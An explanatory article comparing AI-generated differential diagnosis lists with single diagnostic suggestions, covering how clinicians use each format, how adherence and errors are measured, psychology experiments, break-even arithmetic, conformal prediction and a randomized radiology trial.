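# AI-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists Compared with Single Diagnostic Suggestions

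## What a differential diagnosis list is, and how its effect on clinicians is measured

A differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ordered by likelihood. Clinicians routinely draw up such lists, and diagnostic software can produce them too. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that processes a patient's history or a scan may give a ranked list of possible diagnoses or a single suggestion, which is one diagnosis with or without reasons. The same model can produce both forms, and they can still lead to different decisions. A list may include a disease that the clinician had not thought of, but it also leaves more of the choice to the clinician, who may choose badly. Finding out which form leads to more accurate diagnoses therefore requires measuring the clinician's diagnoses as well as the model's. This is difficult because, when the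 AI gives a list, there are several ways to define whether the clinician followed it.

### How clinicians form and narrow a differential

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis (one condition or a list), and then gathers more information. A broad list narrows as results come in. Once only one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for all the signs and fits the patient's circumstances, and whether one disease is enough to explain the findings.

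The first version of the list usually comes from pattern recognition, starting from the main complaint and basic facts such as age and sex. Ideally, writes Mandell, in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a chapter of the MSD Manual, each item then receives an estimated probability, which the history, the examination and any tests push up or down. In a patient with chest pain, for instance, a swollen and tender leg makes a blood clot in the lung more likely. Two separate questions go into the estimate, according to Cahan and Cimino (2017), in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*: how well the patient's findings match the disease, and how common the disease is in patients of this kind. In the notation of probability theory,

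P(disease | findings) ∝ P(findings | disease) × P(disease).

A disease that is twenty times as common as another but fits the findings a quarter as well is still five times as probable. This is why an unusual presentation of a common disease often ranks above a typical presentation of a rare one.

The decision to treat depends on the benefits and harms of treatment as well as the probability of disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, R the harm of treating one who does not, and p the probability of the disease. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × R, or equivalently when p exceeds R / (B + R). Mandell gives the example of clot-dissolving treatment for a suspected heart attack. If the drug kills 1% of the patients who did not need it and saves 3% of those who did, the threshold is 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%, so the doctor should treat some patients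 who probably are not having a heart attack. The National Academies note that the threshold for testing or treating becomes quite low for conditions that kill quickly, such as a tear in the aorta.

Dangerous conditions therefore belong on the list even when they are improbable. *Developing a Case-Specific Differential Diagnosis* (2008), a chapter for medical students from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM), gives the example of a 71-year-old man with flank pain. He most likely has a kidney stone, but the doctor must first consider an abdominal aortic aneurysm. The chapter also warns against premature closure and anchoring, two habits that a list should counteract. Premature closure means no longer considering alternatives once one diagnosis seems to fit. Anchoring means staying too close to the first diagnosis considered. That diagnosis may be the clinician's own or the AI's.

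A differential diagnosis list can be ordered by likelihood or by danger. If a program puts the most dangerous condition first, scoring that condition as the program's most likely diagnosis will make the program look less accurate than it is.

### How software produces a list

Programs that generate differentials date from the 1970s, according to *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*. Users of QMR, DXplain or Isabel entered the patient's findings, and the program matched them against a database of diseases (more than 2,400 in DXplain) and returned a list. Cahan and Cimino objected that such programs ignored how common each disease was. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* attributes the infrequent use of QMR and similar programs to lengthy data entry.

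An image classifier, which is the usual kind of AI for skin photographs and scans, works with a set of diagnoses that its developers fixed beforehand. For each image it computes a score z for every diagnosis in the set, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(n))].

Sorting the diagnoses by p produces the list. If the screen shows only the top diagnosis, the clinician gets a single suggestion, which is always the same as the first item on the list. If it shows p for every diagnosis in the set, the clinician gets what researchers call multiclass probabilities. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, built a classifier for pictures of the eardrum and averaged the probabilities from five networks, but the clinicians in their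 experiment saw only the resulting categories. Leaving out the probabilities can matter a good deal because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a 91% probability of cancer calls for different action than a 54% probability, although cancer is the top diagnosis both times.

A large language model writes its list as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probabilities it computes are for the next token, not for each disease, as Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*. They tried to extract disease probabilities from two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, using the records of 660 hospital patients. They either asked the model for a percentage or took the probability it assigned to the answer "yes". Neither method did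 much better than chance at separating patients with sepsis, arrhythmia or heart failure from patients without, and the second always produced a figure between 0.323 and 0.337. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models estimate probabilities. Still, the order of a written list need not come from any computed ranking, and Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model-Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, observe that such diagnostic systems still lack a quantitative measure of how strongly the case supports each diagnosis.

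A language model may give one diagnosis when asked for a single answer and put a different one first when asked for five. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave GPT-4 the same 20 radiology cases under both instructions. Its single suggestion was correct in 75% of cases, and the first diagnosis on its list was correct in 65%. This difference of two cases may be due to chance, but a classifier could not have produced any difference.

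### What it means to follow a list

Take an invented case. A 54-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with two days of chest pain that worsens when she breathes in, a slight fever and a fast pulse. An AI system gives this list:

1. Pneumonia
2. Viral pleurisy (inflammation of the lining of the lung)
3. Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung)
4. Pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart)
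5. Heart attack

A scan later shows a pulmonary embolism. Suppose also that the system, set to give a single suggestion, would have given pneumonia.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first-ranked diagnosis is correct, and top-k accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis is anywhere among the first k on the list. The invented case is a failure for top-1 accuracy but a success for top-3 and top-5. Top-k accuracy can never fall as k grows, so a high top-5 figure partly reflects the list's length. A longer list can also include more irrelevant conditions, so *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which evaluated a symptom checker from the company Babylon Health, also reported precision, the share of listed conditions that are relevant. If only one disease is correct, a five-item list that contains it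 has a precision of 20%, while a correct single suggestion has 100%.

These figures describe the AI alone. The basic measure for clinicians is adherence, the share of cases in which the clinician's final diagnosis matches the AI's. Overruling (some papers call it overriding) means giving a different final diagnosis. Both terms are clear enough with a single suggestion, but less so with a list. As an example, suppose four doctors see the list above and each writes down one diagnosis.

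| Doctor's final diagnosis | Correct? | If only the first item counts | If any item counts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (item 1) | No | Adheres | Adheres | Commission and omission |
| Pulmonary embolism (item 3) | Yes | Overrules | Adheres | None |
| Pericarditis (item 4) | No | Overrules | Adheres | Commission and omission |
| Rib fracture (not listed) | No | Overrules | Overrules | Omission |

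The same four answers give an adherence of 25% by the first rule and 75% by the second. The doctor who wrote pulmonary embolism made the best possible use of the list, but the first-item rule counts her the same as the colleague who rejected all five items. "The clinician followed the AI" may mean that the clinician took the first item or any item, and researchers have to state which. Spitzer and colleagues scored their main analysis on the first item. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, counted a match when the physician's first diagnosis agreed with any suggestion that the AI had rated as highly likely. Percentages from these two studies cannot be compared directly because the scoring rules differ.

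The last column of the table also uses the terms "commission error" and "omission error". A commission error is accepting a wrong diagnosis that the AI suggested. It is the usual sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An omission error is rejecting or passing over a correct diagnosis that the AI suggested. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* uses "omission" in much this way. In older research on decision support, however, an omission error is a failure to act because the computer gave no prompt, a definition that *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* repeats. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for example, counts the dangerous prescriptions that users missed when the software raised no alert.

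A single suggestion is either right or wrong, so a clinician can accept a wrong diagnosis or reject a right one, but not both. A clinician given a list can make both errors in the same answer. The doctor who wrote pneumonia accepted a wrong item and passed over the right one two lines further down. Adding the two error rates for a list therefore counts some answers twice.

A match also doesn't prove that the AI influenced the doctor. The first doctor might have written pneumonia without help. Cusacovich and colleagues could check this because their system also generated suggestions during consultations in which the physician didn't see them. When those hidden suggestions were wrong, the physician's first diagnosis still matched them in 38.8% of consultations, after statistical adjustment. Doctors and models make some of the same errors, so only agreement above that baseline can count as adoption.

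### The designs in use

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes (written patient cases) and from reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose stored images or cases with and without aid. The experiments don't all compare the same things.

In the direct design, some clinicians receive a list and others a single suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to one of four groups: no AI, a single suggestion, a list of five diagnoses, or a chain-of-thought explanation, which sets out step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis. Few other researchers have compared lists and single suggestions directly.

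Studies far more often compare a list with no list. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), clinicians first wrote down three to ten diagnoses unaided. They then revised their lists, some using internet search and the others using a language model, with search optional. Such a trial can show that a list helps, but not that it helps more than a single suggestion would.

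Other researchers compare each clinician's answers before and after advice. Yi and colleagues had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 images and then, three months later, diagnose them again with the AI's output. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* took the same approach with Isabel, counting the important diagnoses that users added after seeing the list. This design shows who changed their mind and in which direction. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024) defines eight possible outcomes, based on whether the physician was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the physician then switched. Surprisingly, in 3.9% of cases in the underlying data, the physician and AI were both right and the physician switched to a wrong diagnosis anyway. A list would need twelve outcomes, because the correct diagnosis could be first, lower down, or missing.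 However, a second look may change answers by itself, and researchers can't measure that effect without a group that looks twice unaided.

In the last design, experimenters plant errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Because the experimenters choose the error rate, this design can measure how clinicians react to a mistake but not how often they would encounter one. For a list, the experimenters must also decide what kind of mistake to plant. They can move the true diagnosis down to third place, to test whether clinicians search the list, or leave it out, to test whether clinicians are willing to choose a diagnosis that isn't on it.

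### What a fair comparison holds constant

Comparing a group that sees a list with a group that sees a single suggestion shows the effect of the format only if the rest of the advice and the task are the same. The first thing to match is the model's accuracy. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a radiologist who always copied the top diagnosis would have scored 75% with the single suggestion and 65% with the list, a difference caused by the accuracy of that diagnosis and not by the format. The cleanest solution is to make the list's first item identical to the single suggestion, so that the groups differ only in items two to five. The list had the right answer somewhere in 80% of cases, but the extra chance of including it needs no correction because it comes from listing more diagnoses.

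Both groups must also see the same cases, and the mix of cases affects the result. A list can make up for a wrong first diagnosis only if the correct one appears lower down. By the figures just given, this was so in 15% of the radiology cases, or three out of 20. A study will overstate the benefit of a list if most of its cases are of this kind, and it can't show the benefit at all if none are.

The amount of explanation is harder to equalize. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's single suggestions averaged 63 words, its chain-of-thought explanations 189, and its lists, which gave a short justification for each of five diseases, 209. The group shown lists therefore had about three times as much text to read as the group shown single suggestions, as well as more diagnoses to consider.

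The measured effect also depends on whether clinicians can give one answer or several. A doctor allowed three answers could copy the first three items of the invented list and be marked correct without judging the embolism more likely than pneumonia. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. The AI's benefit was statistically significant when any of the three counted but inconclusive when only the first did. The appropriate score depends on what the doctor must do next. If further tests will follow, having the disease among the three may be enough, but a doctor who must start treatment at once has to choose one diagnosis.

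Experiments also need to control when doctors see suggestions. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a trial with 297 general practitioners, doctors who saw a list before gathering further information were more accurate than doctors without one. Doctors who saw the remaining alternatives only after committing to a diagnosis showed no clear gain. If an experiment showed lists early and single suggestions late, the effect of timing could easily be mistaken for an advantage of lists.

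## What theory and tests of AI alone predict

A list can make up for a wrong first diagnosis if the correct one is lower down, but it may distract the clinician when the first diagnosis is right. Tests of AI alone can measure how often each situation arises, but not what clinicians do in them. Predictions about clinicians come from psychology, mostly from experiments with lists that people wrote.

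### Arguments for and against a list

A list can include a correct diagnosis that the model did not rank first. It should also counter premature closure, because a doctor who reads only "pneumonia" may stop there, but has to consider pulmonary embolism at least briefly if it is also listed.

Briefly naming more possible diagnoses can change which tests people think are worth ordering. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described to 148 medical students a 43-year-old woman with lupus (an immune disease) who took steroids and had had a fever and a headache for two days. Half the students then read that many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. The other half read the same sentence with five diagnoses in it, among them an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who saw only sinusitis, 20% thought a CT scan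 of the head was worth ordering, compared with 32% of those who saw all five. Both groups were told that many diagnoses were possible, which an AI's single suggestion usually would not mention, so the difference between an AI's list and its single suggestion may be larger. However, the case had no stated answer, so the study does not show whether the longer list would lead to more correct diagnoses.

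Redelmeier and colleagues favour support theory as the explanation. It holds that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, so a possibility seems likelier once somebody spells it out. In another of their experiments, 52 physicians considered a man in hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival beyond ten years. The four outcomes covered every possibility, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about because the alternatives were left vague. A single diagnostic suggestion also names one possibility and leaves the others vague, so support theory predicts that physicians will overestimate its probability.

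The same effect is also an argument against lists, because naming more diagnoses lowers the probability given to the first one even when it is right. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 junior hospital doctors about a young woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Those who had to divide 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above" gave gastroenteritis 31% on average. Those whose form also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease gave it 16%. This drop is useful if the woman has appendicitis but harmful if she has gastroenteritis.

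Lists also take longer to read, and a clinician short of time may give each item less thought or read only the first. A list of five plausible diagnoses can look complete, so the clinician may not search for a sixth.

### Fault trees and missing diagnoses

The classic evidence on the last objection comes from outside medicine. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a diagram leaves out, and they later described the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The diagram was a fault tree, which shows the ways something can go wrong, in this case why a car fails to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged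 to each branch.

Other participants saw a pruned tree that was missing three of the six branches. They should have moved the missing branches' whole share to "all other problems", but they moved only a little of it there and gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see.

| Participants | Deleted branches | "All other problems" with the full tree | What it should have been with the pruned tree | What participants gave |
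|---|---|---|---|---|
| College students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| College students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. With the same branches missing, however, the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students about 16%. *Facts vs. Fears* reports on only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little but came closer. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations, including that participants trusted whoever drew the tree to have included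 everything important. Their results instead favoured availability, meaning that people fail to think of causes the tree does not show.

The experiments don't show that a longer list hides an omission better than a shorter one. They compared a full tree with a pruned one, so the shorter tree hid more because it left out more. A test of length would delete the same branch from a long tree and a short one and compare how well people noticed. If the results carry over to diagnosis at all, they count against the single suggestion, which is the most heavily pruned tree possible. A list of five looks like an attempt to cover the possibilities, but the experiments don't show whether readers would see a single diagnosis that way.

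*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 90 medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students had an alphabetical checklist of 17 possible causes, which included the correct diagnosis for half of the cases. These students were right in 75% of cases when the correct diagnosis was on the checklist and 43% when it wasn't. Students without a checklist were right in 49% of cases, and the difference between 43% and 49% may well be due to chance.

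Students given the incomplete checklist still included the missing disease among the possibilities they wrote down themselves in 66% of cases, compared with 69% for a group who wrote down possibilities without any checklist. Their confidence averaged 68 on a scale from 10 to 100, compared with 59 in the group that gave only a final diagnosis, although they were no more accurate. However, the group who wrote their own lists averaged 65, so much of the rise may come from the act of listing. Students also took longer with the incomplete checklist, at 4 minutes 20 seconds per case, against just under 3 minutes for those who gave only a diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows little harm from an incomplete list compared with no list, though Kämmer and colleagues had warned the students that the answer might be missing. No student received a single suggestion, right or wrong, so the experiment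 did not test how an incomplete list compares with a wrong single suggestion.

### Evaluative AI

Some researchers think that advice should start from what the clinician is considering, which neither a list nor a single suggestion does. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects to any system that recommends an answer and then defends it. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who are equally good judges. Bluster always tells you the right decision and gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision software works like Bluster, and that this makes people either fixate on the recommendation or ignore it. He proposes evaluative AI, which would work like Prudence. It would help the clinician narrow the options and provide evidence on whichever ones the clinician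 wants to examine, without recommending one.

Miller's example is a program that classifies skin lesions into seven categories. For one patient, it highlights three as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a precancerous rough patch). The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and sees that the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma. A program that simply recommended basal cell carcinoma would typically show only the evidence for it.

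One way to compute such evidence is the weight of evidence, which *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) builds into a working tool for skin images. In its usual form, the weight that a finding e lends to a diagnosis h is

W = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)].

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, 30% of basal cell carcinomas bleed and 10% of other lesions do, so bleeding has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If 20% of basal cell carcinomas are asymmetrical and 50% of other lesions are, asymmetry has a weight of log 0.4, or about −0.9. When a lesion has both features, the weights nearly cancel out, and a doctor who sees them can tell why the case is hard, which a probability alone would not show.

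Evaluative AI, like a differential diagnosis list, offers several candidates, but Miller would not rank them. He suggests showing every option whose probability is within some distance of the highest, perhaps without the probabilities, because people may fixate on a visible favourite as they would on a recommendation. He also doubts that keeping an open mind is enough. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on one diagnosis did badly and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who did best picked a diagnosis quickly and then looked for evidence against it. By that account, doctors need counter-evidence as well as a list of diagnoses.

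*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of AI support: evidence for and against hypotheses, a recommendation, and an explanation without a recommendation. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when they saw the evidence, but they also rejected good advice slightly more often than when they got a recommendation. The evidence format differed in both the number of options and the presence of counter-evidence, so the study doesn't show whether listing several options caused the improvement.

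Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may also ignore evidence, and that his approach will probably demand more mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that decision makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation, and describes the approach as suited to high-stakes decisions when there is time to explore. A dermatology clinic may have that time, but emergency departments often don't.

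### A break-even calculation

Arithmetic can show how much a list has to achieve before it beats a single suggestion. Suppose that the AI's first item is right in 65% of cases and that its list contains the answer in 80%. Those two figures match GPT-4's lists in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, but all the figures for clinicians that follow are invented. Clinicians end up right in 90% of cases when the first item is right. With a single suggestion that is wrong, they still find the correct diagnosis in 20% of cases. Their overall accuracy with single suggestions is then

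0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.655, or 65.5%.

With a list, the 35% of cases in which the first item is wrong divide into 15% with the answer lower down and 20% with no answer on the list. Let clinicians pick the correct lower item in a share q of the former. In the latter, let them be right only 10% of the time, on the theory that a full-looking list discourages further search. Overall accuracy is

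0.65 × 0.90 + 0.15 × q + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.605 + 0.15q.

Clinicians using the list would exceed 65.5% accuracy only if they chose the correct lower item more than one third of the time. They would reach 68% if they chose it half the time and 75.5% if they never missed it.

The figures so far include no harm from the list when its first item is correct. The gastroenteritis example suggests that the list might draw some clinicians away from a correct diagnosis. The next table changes only the number for this harm.

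| Clinicians right with a list when its first item is right | Share of correct lower items they must pick to break even |
|---|---|
| 90% | 33% |
| 88% | 42% |
| 85% | 55% |
| 80% | 77% |

Small losses matter when the first item is right, because this happens in 65% of cases, while the answer is lower on the list in 15%. Each percentage point lost in the first group therefore takes a gain of 4.3 points in the second to offset. If the value in the left-hand column is below about 75%, the list does worse than a single suggestion even if clinicians never overlook a correct lower item.

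The figure of 10% for cases in which the answer is missing also deserves suspicion. It assumes that an incomplete list does more harm than a wrong single suggestion, which neither the fault trees nor the checklist experiment shows. If clinicians did equally badly with both, at 20%, a list would only need them to pick the correct lower item more than 20% of the time. The general condition makes the dependence plain. Write f, m and a for the shares of cases in which the answer is first, lower down and absent. Let w be the clinicians' success rate after a wrong single suggestion, v their success rate when the list lacks the answer, and d the drop in their success rate, caused by the list, when its first item is right. The list wins if

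q > w + (a / m)(w − v) + (f / m)d.

Both of the added terms grow as m shrinks. If the lower items on a list rarely include the correct diagnosis, the list has few chances to offset any harm it does.

### Top-k accuracy in tests without clinicians

Tests of AI alone supply f, m and a, and the values vary widely with the cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Differential-Diagnosis Lists Generated by Generative Pretrained Transformer 3 Chatbot* (2023), by Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, tested an early version of ChatGPT on 30 vignettes of patients with common complaints. Its first diagnosis was correct in 53.3% of cases, its first five included the correct diagnosis in 83.3%, and its first ten did in 93.3%.

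Lists improved less on single suggestions when cases were harder. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) used 75 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, which are known for being difficult. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases and in its top three in 42%. Its full lists averaged more than 15 diagnoses, and those of the older GPT-3.5 averaged 30, which few doctors would read to the end. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* covers 324 radiology quiz cases. Counting the top three answers instead of only the first raised each model's accuracy by only seven or eight percentage points.

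The table below applies the break-even condition to these results. It uses the same invented figures as before, in which clinicians are right 20% of the time after a wrong single suggestion and 10% of the time when the list lacks the answer, and lose no accuracy when the list's first item is right.

| Model and cases | First item right | Answer on the list | Wrong first items that the list makes up for | Share of correct lower items clinicians must pick |
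|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ChatGPT, common complaints, five items | 53.3% | 83.3% | 64% | 26% |
| GPT-4, difficult hospital cases, three items | 22% | 42% | 26% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus, radiology quiz, three items | 54.0% | 62.0% | 17% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, radiology quiz, three items | 41.0% | 49.4% | 14% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, radiology quiz, three items | 33.9% | 41.0% | 11% | Over 100%, so the list cannot win |

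Current models will be more accurate than these older ones, but the pattern doesn't depend on the models' age. Under these assumptions, a list is worth most when a wrong first answer is a near miss, and least when the model has misunderstood the case. The results also depend heavily on the assumed harm of an incomplete list. Without that harm, the last column would be 20% in every row.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* examined 104 complex cases and sorted each listed diagnosis by body system. The diagnoses on a list tended to involve the same system, often not the one affected by the patient's actual disease. If a model's first diagnosis is wrongly a heart condition, its second and third are likely to be heart conditions too. A list of five diagnoses may reflect only one idea about the case, and so do less to counter premature closure than its length suggests.

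A list can sometimes help without containing the correct diagnosis. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* reports tests of two models on 90 patients, half of whom had waited more than seven and a half years from first symptoms to the end of their evaluation. The models' diagnostic rates were 13.3% and 10.0%, but evaluators judged the lists helpful in 23.3% and 16.7% of cases, on a scale that gave credit for closely related conditions. Seeing a related condition on the list might lead a doctor to order the right test. The break-even calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts every list without the exact diagnosis as a failure.

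### When the whole differential has to be right

Top-k accuracy requires one correct item and disregards the rest of the list. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter standard to 21 language models, using 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual. Each case reveals the patient's story in stages, with questions at each stage about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis or treatment. Once the models had full information, they named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. They did much worse at giving an appropriate differential, with failure rates that Rao and colleagues describe as "often exceeding 0.80".

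Models that can name a disease may also be better at writing a list than this result suggests, because the scoring was strict. Every question in the teaching cases asks the user to select all the answers that apply. The models replied in free text, and medical students matched each reply to the fixed options. A reply earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one, and anything less counted as a failure. For example, if a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right in 0.85 to the power of 10, or about 20%, of attempts and fail the other 80%.

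A list that failed by this rule could still have been useful. If it contained the patient's disease and four sensible alternatives but lacked a sixth condition in the answer key, it would fail under Rao and colleagues' rule but count as correct under top-5 accuracy. The final-diagnosis questions also came later in each case, when the model had more test results.

Even so, some of the weakness is real. Rao and colleagues also report that models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses under a more lenient measure, which evidently gave credit for partly correct answers, since overall scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. They conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, where physicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because it doesn't distinguish leaving out a correct condition from adding a wrong one,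 and only leaving one out resembles premature closure. The difference also matters to clinicians, because a missing condition may lead them to miss the diagnosis, while an extra one adds some reading time.

Each company's later models generally beat its earlier ones on a combined score for all stages, and GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 were among the leaders. Differentials were still the weakest stage. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, scored 5 percentage points lower on them than on choosing tests. Rao and colleagues switched off the optional reasoning settings, and their analysis ended in December 2025, so the results probably understate what models can now do. However, the cases were public and may have been in some models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

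### How to decide the length of a list

The simplest rule is to show a fixed number of diagnoses, usually three, five or ten. Clinicians know what to expect, and researchers can compare models easily. But the list is the same length whether the case is obvious or puzzling. If the model gives shingles a probability of 97%, the other four diagnoses in a list of five are only filler, and in a puzzling case the correct diagnosis may be ranked sixth and left out.

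A score cut-off lets the length of the list vary. The program can show every diagnosis with a probability above, say, 5%, or add diagnoses until their probabilities total 90%. Both methods depend on accurate probabilities. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model for East African clinics that attaches a probability to each diagnosis. Its calibration error was 0.275, meaning the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 27 percentage points on average. With errors that large, a 5% cut-off is unreliable. The model's top three diagnoses included the right one in all ten test cases, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The cases also came from the same templates as much of the model's training data.

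Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects for unreliable probabilities by checking them against past cases. Suppose that developers want the correct diagnosis to be on the list for at least 90% of patients, and that they have 99 past patients whose diagnoses are certain. They proceed as follows:

1. For each past patient, they take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score marks a case in which the model was far off.
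2. They sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Say that it is 0.92.
3. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis whose own score is at most 0.92, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones. The score of the true diagnosis is then equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores. In at least 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, so the true diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the lists longer.

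With this cut-off, a patient whose top five probabilities are 0.70, 0.15, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02 gets a list of three diagnoses, while a patient with one diagnosis at 0.97 gets a single suggestion. Whether the clinician sees a list or a single suggestion therefore depends on the case, and the length of the list gives some indication of how uncertain the model is.

The guarantee applies to the average over all patients, so a program can meet it while missing most cases of rare diseases. If 95% of patients have common illnesses and 5% have rare ones, a program that lists the right diagnosis for 94% of the common cases and 14% of the rare ones still reaches 90% overall. The guarantee also stops holding when a hospital's patients change, as they would in an epidemic. The method needs a score for every candidate diagnosis, which a language model that only writes a list does not provide.

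### From an accurate list to a better diagnosis

Guaranteeing that the list contains the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases would lower the break-even point in the earlier calculation. If the first item were still right in 65% of cases, the correct diagnosis would be lower on the list in 25% and absent in 10%, and clinicians would need to pick the correct lower item only 24% of the time instead of 33%. But a higher guarantee usually means longer lists with more wrong diagnoses, which may make clinicians less likely to pick the correct one. No test of the model alone can show which effect is larger.

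High top-k accuracy can also come from cases in which clinicians need no help. Suppose that clinicians working alone are right in 70 of 100 cases, and that an AI's lists contain the answer in 80. Those 80 could include all 30 of the cases that the clinicians get wrong, or only ten of them. Top-k accuracy is 80% either way, but the lists could correct three times as many errors if they cover all 30. In the 2023 study by Hirosawa and colleagues, the comparison physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 93.3% of the 30 vignettes. ChatGPT's ten-item lists contained the answer in the same share, and they could have helped those physicians in two vignettes at most.

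Clinicians may not use an AI's list even when it includes a diagnosis they had not considered. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, the model working alone listed the correct diagnosis more often than the clinicians who had its help.

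## The randomized comparison of a list with a single diagnosis in radiology

In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, neither a list nor a single suggestion made radiologists significantly more accurate than those without AI, but a chain-of-thought explanation did. The researchers conclude that visible reasoning helps radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, and that a list discourages them from thinking beyond it. Their figures give little support to the claim about reasoning and do not settle the claim about lists.

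### Design and main results

The 101 radiologists worked in the United States and had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. A market research firm recruited and paid them, and they took part online, with no time limit and no bonus for correct answers. They all diagnosed the same 20 cases, in random order, and typed each diagnosis in their own words. Each case consisted of about 55 words of description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a public quiz that normally offers multiple-choice answers. Three radiologists on the research team rated a sample of quiz cases for difficulty, and the team excluded the very easy and very hard ones.

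The researchers gave credit only for fully correct answers. For example, they gave no credit for "metabolic toxicity" in a case of manganese poisoning. The results were similar when they accepted such partial answers.

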